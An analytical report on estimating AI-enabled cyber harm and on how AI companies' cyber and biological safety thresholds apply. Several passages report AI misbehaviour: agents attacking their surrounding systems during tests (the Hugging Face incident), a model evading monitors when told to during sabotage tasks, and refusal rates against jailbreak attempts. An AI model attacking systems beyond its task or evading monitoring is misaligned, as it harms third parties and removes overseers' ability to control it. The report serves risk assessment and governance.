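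The decreases need explaining, since an attacker can ignore an unhelpful tool. The simulated experts thought that AI could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which Barrett and colleagues identify as a statistical cause of the decreases. For quantities, the method uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If a hypothetical baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the mean is 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15 while keeping the most likely value at 10 lowers the mean to 10. Expected harm then falls by about a quarter, even though the most likely value is the same.

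Guru and colleagues also question whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk they pose. Their evidence is more persuasive than the simulated estimates because it comes from real misuse.

### Where the three categories fit

In these risk models, capability uplift mainly raises the chance of success and the number of actors, while throughput uplift mainly raises the number of attempts per actor. In the rough calculation for AI that solves both benchmarks, nearly half of the increase comes from the chance of success, a third from extra gangs, about an eighth from extra attempts and the rest from damage. On these figures, AI gives ransomware gangs mostly capability uplift.

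That reading assumes the extra gangs had lacked the skill. In the workshop, some experts said the hardest barrier for new affiliates is getting an established ransomware group to accept them, rather than anything technical. LockBit, once the most active of these groups, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI that makes attacks cheaper might help a skilled gang afford the deposit, which would be throughput uplift even though it adds an actor.

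Autonomy could change several of the factors, although it is not a separate one. The limit of 150 attempts a year assumes that six gang members do the work, that each attempt takes about five person-days, and that poor coordination halves their capacity. If an agent reduced the human work to half a person-day per attempt, the same six people could make about 1,500 attempts a year. The simulated experts raised the number only from 200 to 250, even for AI that solves both benchmarks. They may be right that fear of the police would hold gangs back, but their estimate allows for only a small effect from agents that do most of the work.

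*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) warns that if AI systems operate with full autonomy at machine speed, the volume of attacks may depend on what AI can do rather than on the number of criminals. The expected-harm calculation still excludes harm without an attacker, such as the Medicare breach.

### Two models from 2026

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues built on the 2025 work. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in harm a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. Low-skill, high-volume attacks such as phishing and ordinary malware account for 73% of the increase.

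The 73% figure mostly reflects an assumption, so it is weak support for putting common crime first. Anterola and colleagues chose figures for each type of attack that would add up to $500 billion, and they say that the dominance of low-skill attacks is "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". They also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and more capable attackers would account for most of the rest.

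GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers a narrower danger, worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. It identifies the main bottleneck as an "elite exploit" that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gains high privileges on the machines it takes over, and works on widely used software. It then estimates how many attackers could make one, how many would be willing to release it, and what damage would follow.

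In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters considered a world in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits. Their median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. None of the nine 2025 scenarios involves such a worm, so a ranking based on them would have missed what may be one of the largest dangers.

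### How far to trust the numbers

All these estimates rely on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study for the SaferAI work, explains that AI risks have too little history to be estimated any other way at first. But some of the questions are very hard to answer. The 2025 models tie the size of a ransom to Cybench, partly because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, although Barrett and colleagues admit that the two are probably not closely related. One human expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes did worse, estimating a smaller effect for a more capable AI, as with the chance of running code in the table. That makes no sense, because the question stated that the more capable AI could also do every easier task.

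Even the baseline depends on how one reads the records. Barrett and colleagues treat each LockBit affiliate as one person when they estimate 350 attempts, but as a whole gang when they count actors. If LockBit's affiliates were gangs, the estimate from the same records would be about 35 attempts per gang. Readers can find such problems only because the researchers published their working, which is an advantage over a label such as "high risk".

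The method handles dependence between the steps of an attack fairly well, since the experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. Dependence between the larger factors is a bigger problem, because the method treats them as unrelated. Suppose half the gangs make 50 attempts a year with a 2% success rate, and the other half make 350 with a 10.8% success rate. The averages are still 200 attempts and 6.4%, which multiply to 12.8 successes per gang. The true average is 19.4, because the gangs that make more attempts also succeed more often. A similar pattern is likely in practice. According to a point raised at the workshop, the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80% of all listings.

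Rare disasters can also dominate the total. A 1% annual chance of a $10 billion attack adds $100 million a year to expected harm, about as much as the whole ransomware scenario without AI. Few experts can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, but that difference changes expected harm by $200 million a year. Barrett and colleagues suggest modelling these extreme events separately, and note that some decision-makers prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount.

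A commenter called Fabien made a broader objection in the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Fabien argued that if an attack became very profitable, many more criminals would try it, and victims who lost enough money would improve their defences. Experts who estimate total damage directly can allow for both changes, but a chain of narrow questions leaves them out. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. But it agreed that being static was probably the biggest drawback of its current risk models. For example, a single figure for attacks per actor doesn't capture well how things would change after a first attack. SaferAI said it would like to use both approaches and compare them.

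That seems the right plan, since a direct estimate is probably better for judging the overall size of the danger, while the detailed version is better for deciding what to do about it. SaferAI had not yet checked its results against real incidents. There is no such check on the effect of AI, but the baseline passes a crude one. Scaling up the gangs' income to all affiliates gives about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with $813 million recorded worldwide in 2024.

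The estimates have also quickly become outdated. The "current" AI in them solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench from their own measures because AI was solving about 93%. The column for AI that solves both benchmarks is probably the better guide to late 2026. Its estimates may still be too low, because short puzzles are weak evidence of whether an agent can take over a whole network, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

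### When this ranking differs from one based on bottlenecks

Weaponization and reconnaissance have the largest cost shares in the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues. In the ransomware scenario, the corresponding steps have a 100% chance of success even without AI, because a gang that rents its malware and scans the internet for known flaws can hardly fail at either. AI help with these steps can therefore only save time or improve the later steps.

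The two rankings should roughly agree if attackers are short of labour and would spend any savings on more attacks. They will differ if something else limits the gang, such as the police, or if an attack usually fails at a step that costs little to try. SaferAI has its own measure of bottlenecks, which looks for the steps where attacks fail most often. On that measure, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network for gangs without AI, but the order reversed with the AI of late 2025. (These results use the human experts' full ranges, so they needn't match the order of the best guesses.)

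A ranking by expected harm also depends on whether it measures the increase in harm as a proportion or in dollars. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase of the nine scenarios. But if AI tripled a $10 million problem, it would add $20 million of harm, while a 10% increase in a $1 billion problem would add $100 million. A government deciding where to spend money should normally use the dollar figures.

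Ranking by expected harm can also favour defences that don't hinder the attacker. In the baseline, recovery accounts for about 80% of the damage from each successful ransomware attack. If better backups and rehearsals halved that cost, expected harm would fall by about 40%, from $102 million to roughly $61 million a year. A ranking by bottlenecks would not reflect this reduction, because no phase of the attack would have become harder.

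## How AI companies' safety thresholds use the categories

A ranking of dangers helps a company decide which to study first. To decide when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection, companies set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they must test further, add safeguards or stop. The wording of a threshold determines which effects count. If it covers only help given to beginners, a company could release a model that doubles the output of professional gangs without breaking its own rules.

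The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold, which limit what a model can do, the harmful outcomes it could bring about, the estimated risk, or the computing power used to train it. Computing power is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk is the most relevant but the hardest to estimate reliably. For cyberattacks, most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

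### Four versions of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind (2024) built the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added protections. The company said it would put release or further development on hold if a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready. There were two levels for cyberattacks:

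- **Cyber autonomy:** the model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations.
- **Cyber enablement:** the model can enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

Google DeepMind's cyber enablement level is about capability uplift, while its cyber autonomy level, despite the name, is mostly about throughput uplift. The company pointed out that people with limited expertise could already carry out the attacks that cyber autonomy covers, but worried that automation would make them much cheaper and allow them at scale. A separate level for autonomy in general covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company described this danger as misuse too, and left misaligned AI to a future version of its framework.

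In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) redefined both cyber levels in terms of cost. A model would reach the autonomy level if it drastically reduced the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations. "Cyber uplift" replaced cyber enablement, and a model would reach it by reducing the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". The company's focus moved from amateurs to "fairly well-resourced threat actors", who might attack important businesses, governments and infrastructure more often if it cost them less. Both levels were now mainly about throughput uplift, although an amateur's lack of skill could still count as a cost, as it does for Rodriguez and colleagues.

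A tenfold saving is a demanding test. On the average cost shares from the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, if AI cut the cost of weaponization, reconnaissance, actions on objectives and exploitation to zero, the whole attack would be only about 5.6 times cheaper. Delivery would also have to be free for the saving to pass tenfold. A model could therefore make the hardest parts of an attack much easier without reaching the level.

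Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has a single cyber level. A model reaches it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't mention amateurs, costs or automation. A model could reach the level by enabling thousands of new attackers or by helping a few established gangs, if the extra harm were large enough. This avoids arguments about which category an attack belongs to, but it replaces a figure that outsiders could have tried to check with expected harm, which is much harder to estimate.

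When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached the level, it uses a different baseline, which also includes what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. If every company reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, a problem that a fixed baseline avoids.

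Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, released in April, kept the cyber definition. It raised the recommended protection against model theft, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The larger change concerned autonomous systems. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had two levels for models that might undermine human control. A model reached the first when it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight, and the second when even monitoring its written reasoning was no longer enough. In version 3.0 these levels were "illustrative only", with no rule about how much risk was acceptable.

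Version 3.1 turned the first into a "tracked" level, a new type for risks that are significant but not severe, and dropped the second. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google must regularly assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These assessments cover risky uses inside the company as well as public releases, while safeguards against misuse are required only for external releases. The difference makes sense because an agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, whereas criminals can misuse a model only once they have access to it.

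### Two common thresholds

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds of six member companies and found two that recur in various forms. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. A system reaches the second if it can complete a whole attack with no human intervention. The first resembles capability uplift, and the second resembles a fully delegated attack. Throughput uplift has no common threshold, though the Forum gives greater scale and speed as reasons to worry about automation.

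*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 risk analysis from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly tests uplift to human attackers separately from autonomous attack. Separate tests are useful because a high score for a model working alone doesn't show how much it would help novices, who can ignore or spoil its work.

The table paraphrases the six companies' wording as of January 2026. The last column classifies each threshold by the definitions used here, not by the companies' own labels.

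| Company and level | What the model can do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Capability uplift, partly through automation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Capability or throughput uplift, or delegated attack |
| Google DeepMind | Adds severe expected harm by helping with high-impact attacks | Capability or throughput uplift |
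| Meta, Cyber 1 | Takes over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | Delegated attack |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, secure software before defenders can patch them | Capability uplift at the ceiling, plus speed |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through long-form fraud at scale | Throughput uplift |
| Microsoft, High | Gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Capability uplift at the floor |
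| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or an expert use new strategies on hardened targets | Capability uplift at the floor or ceiling |
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them from end to end | Throughput uplift through delegation |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Delegated attack and capability uplift at the ceiling |

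The thresholds' wording only partly supports the Forum's summary. Only Microsoft's threshold names low-skilled attackers. Amazon's attacker already has roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and the other four companies don't specify an attacker. Automation is more common, appearing in four of the six companies' thresholds above. The Forum also drew on discussions with its members, who may apply their thresholds to beginners without writing that down.

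Anthropic's row describes a policy that the company has since replaced. Anthropic (2026) lists four new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026. Google DeepMind's April revision left its row unchanged, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework.

Several thresholds combine categories with an "or", so an announcement that a model has met one is less informative. If a company says only that its model can "enhance or automate" destructive attacks, a hospital can't tell whether to expect attacks from beginners with more skill or from agents that work through the night. The distinction also matters to the company, because checking users' identities may keep a beginner from getting dangerous help but doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving during a test.

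None of the cyber thresholds in the table clearly covers an agent that attacks a system nobody chose as a target. Companies that address this danger do so elsewhere in their frameworks, as Google DeepMind does with its level for stealth.

### Attackers who are already skilled

The Frontier Model Forum also found that company frameworks generally do not cover what highly skilled, well-funded attackers might do with AI. The second half of Microsoft's Critical level is the clear exception. OpenAI's Critical level would include such attackers, since it concerns new strategies against hardened targets, but it describes what the model can do without specifying who might use it.

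The Forum says these attackers may deserve less attention because they may gain less at first from AI tools and may care more about international norms, though it adds that they could also do great harm. The first reason makes sense for capability, because a state agency has fewer gaps in skill for a model to fill. It is less convincing for throughput, because the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 could already spy on companies and used Claude to do most of the work.

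A threshold for such groups would be hard to test, because few companies can recruit intelligence officers for a trial, and the officers couldn't reveal what they could already do. A company could avoid this problem by using the approach in Google DeepMind's version 2.0, because it can estimate how much cheaper an attack becomes without showing that the attack was impossible before.

### How OpenAI applied its "Critical" level

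OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) most explicitly ties the categories to a rule for action. OpenAI gives a danger its closest attention only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as new only if nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The phrase about the actor covers capability uplift, and the phrases about scale and cost cover throughput uplift.

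The severity test fits throughput uplift less well. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A blackout could meet that definition in a day, but a steady rise in invoice fraud against small firms might take years, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would add the separate losses together. Still, the company's High level for cyberattacks concerns increases in the volume of existing attacks, so it evidently thinks greater volume can make the harm severe enough.

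Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must add safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. If a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level, and the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

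The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). In the expert-led tests, it built one chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

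These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples come from very few. Astra also solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's tests, which suggests that it has limits. OpenAI had to judge whether a few strong demonstrations were enough, and it chose the more cautious answer. AISI's results on Zero Energy in December gave that judgement some support.

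It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller work under stricter controls, so development slowed but did not stop completely. It attributed the slowdown partly to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies only once a model has reached the level, and that by then it had strengthened the safeguards. But its own leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, with oversight from a board committee.

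OpenAI responded to one rating with two sets of safeguards, one against malicious users and one against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts, but refusals alone would be weak protection against someone who can keep trying.

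To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI designed tests based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but tests built around a known incident may miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

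OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. The company estimated in August that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Its reasoning includes less incriminating material, and it was sometimes able to evade the monitors when testers told it to do so during sabotage tasks. This safeguard against autonomous harm therefore depends partly on the model not trying to evade it.

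OpenAI had partly anticipated this problem in its framework. In 2025 it warned that a model with strong cyber skills that could also act for long periods without direction might get past the isolation and monitoring the company relied on. But it put long-range autonomy in a "research category", for dangers it could not yet measure well enough to set a threshold. After the Hugging Face incident, the company said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the planned revision as a rewrite of OpenAI's main safety document.

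### Known and novel biological weapons

The thresholds for biological weapons distinguish more clearly between beginners and experts. Anthropic has one level for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel kinds. These correspond roughly to the floor and ceiling of capability uplift. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower level but not the higher one.

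OpenAI makes the same distinction and adds autonomy. A model reaches its High level if it meaningfully helps a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human intervention, when connected to laboratory equipment, is also Critical, so even a known threat can meet this threshold.

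In 2024 Google DeepMind had a similar pair of biological levels, one for amateurs working with known threats and another for experts developing novel ones. It had removed the expert level by version 2.0, and the versions since then refer only to actors with low or medium resources. In April 2026 the company added a level below the existing one, for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have a separate level for the worst that experts might do.

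Companies also revise these thresholds. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". When a company changes a threshold as its models improve, outsiders may reasonably suspect that it did so to allow the next release. But keeping a definition that no longer matched the danger would also be wrong. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each recent revision, so readers can at least see what changed.

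### How much uplift is "significant"

Most of these thresholds depend on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which the companies don't define with a number. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote the thresholds, acknowledges that developers therefore have to judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that this makes it hard to compare decisions across companies.

In the RAND cyber trial, for instance, more novices completed the easiest attack chain with AI, but almost nobody completed the harder ones. The wording of the usual threshold would allow one company to call the first result significant and another to dismiss it because of the second.

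The statistical meaning of "significant" doesn't determine how much uplift a safety threshold requires. With 100,000 people in each group, a rise in the success rate from 10% to 11% would be statistically significant but might add little danger. Conversely, a rise from 10% to 20% would usually not be statistically significant with 75 people in each group, even though twice as many novices would succeed.

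Vague wording can also leave it unclear which categories a threshold covers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, criticises the High cyber level as vague and objects to its emphasis on automation. AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it can automate an attack, and a company that waited for automation would react too late. The objection is fair, since both of OpenAI's examples for that level involve automation. The level's more general phrase about removing bottlenecks could also cover help for people, but that depends on how OpenAI interprets it.

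The companies have a reasonable case for using judgement rather than a fixed pass mark, which would soon be out of date. The Frontier Model Forum says that one test is unlikely to show clearly whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so developers should combine several kinds of evidence. It adds that models may have seen a benchmark's answers in training, and that a benchmark stops being informative once every new model scores near the top. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

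These are good reasons not to rely on a single score, but weaker reasons to leave the amount of acceptable harm undefined. OpenAI has put a figure on severe harm, but not on how much a model may increase its likelihood. If a model raised the annual chance of a $200 billion attack from 1% to 2%, expected harm would rise by $2 billion a year. OpenAI's definition of its levels doesn't specify whether that increase is "meaningful". Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion a year for public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview is very uncertain, but a company could still say in advance whether a figure of that size would stop a release.

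A company could commit to more than it does now and still keep its discretion. It could publish examples of results that it would normally treat as crossing a threshold, such as a given rise in novices' success on a named task, and explain any exceptions. Google DeepMind's criterion of a tenfold cost reduction worked somewhat like this before the company dropped it.

The wording now also has legal consequences, because a regulator checking whether a company kept to its own rules will have to decide what "significant" meant. Anthropic (2026) still describes its policy as voluntary, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
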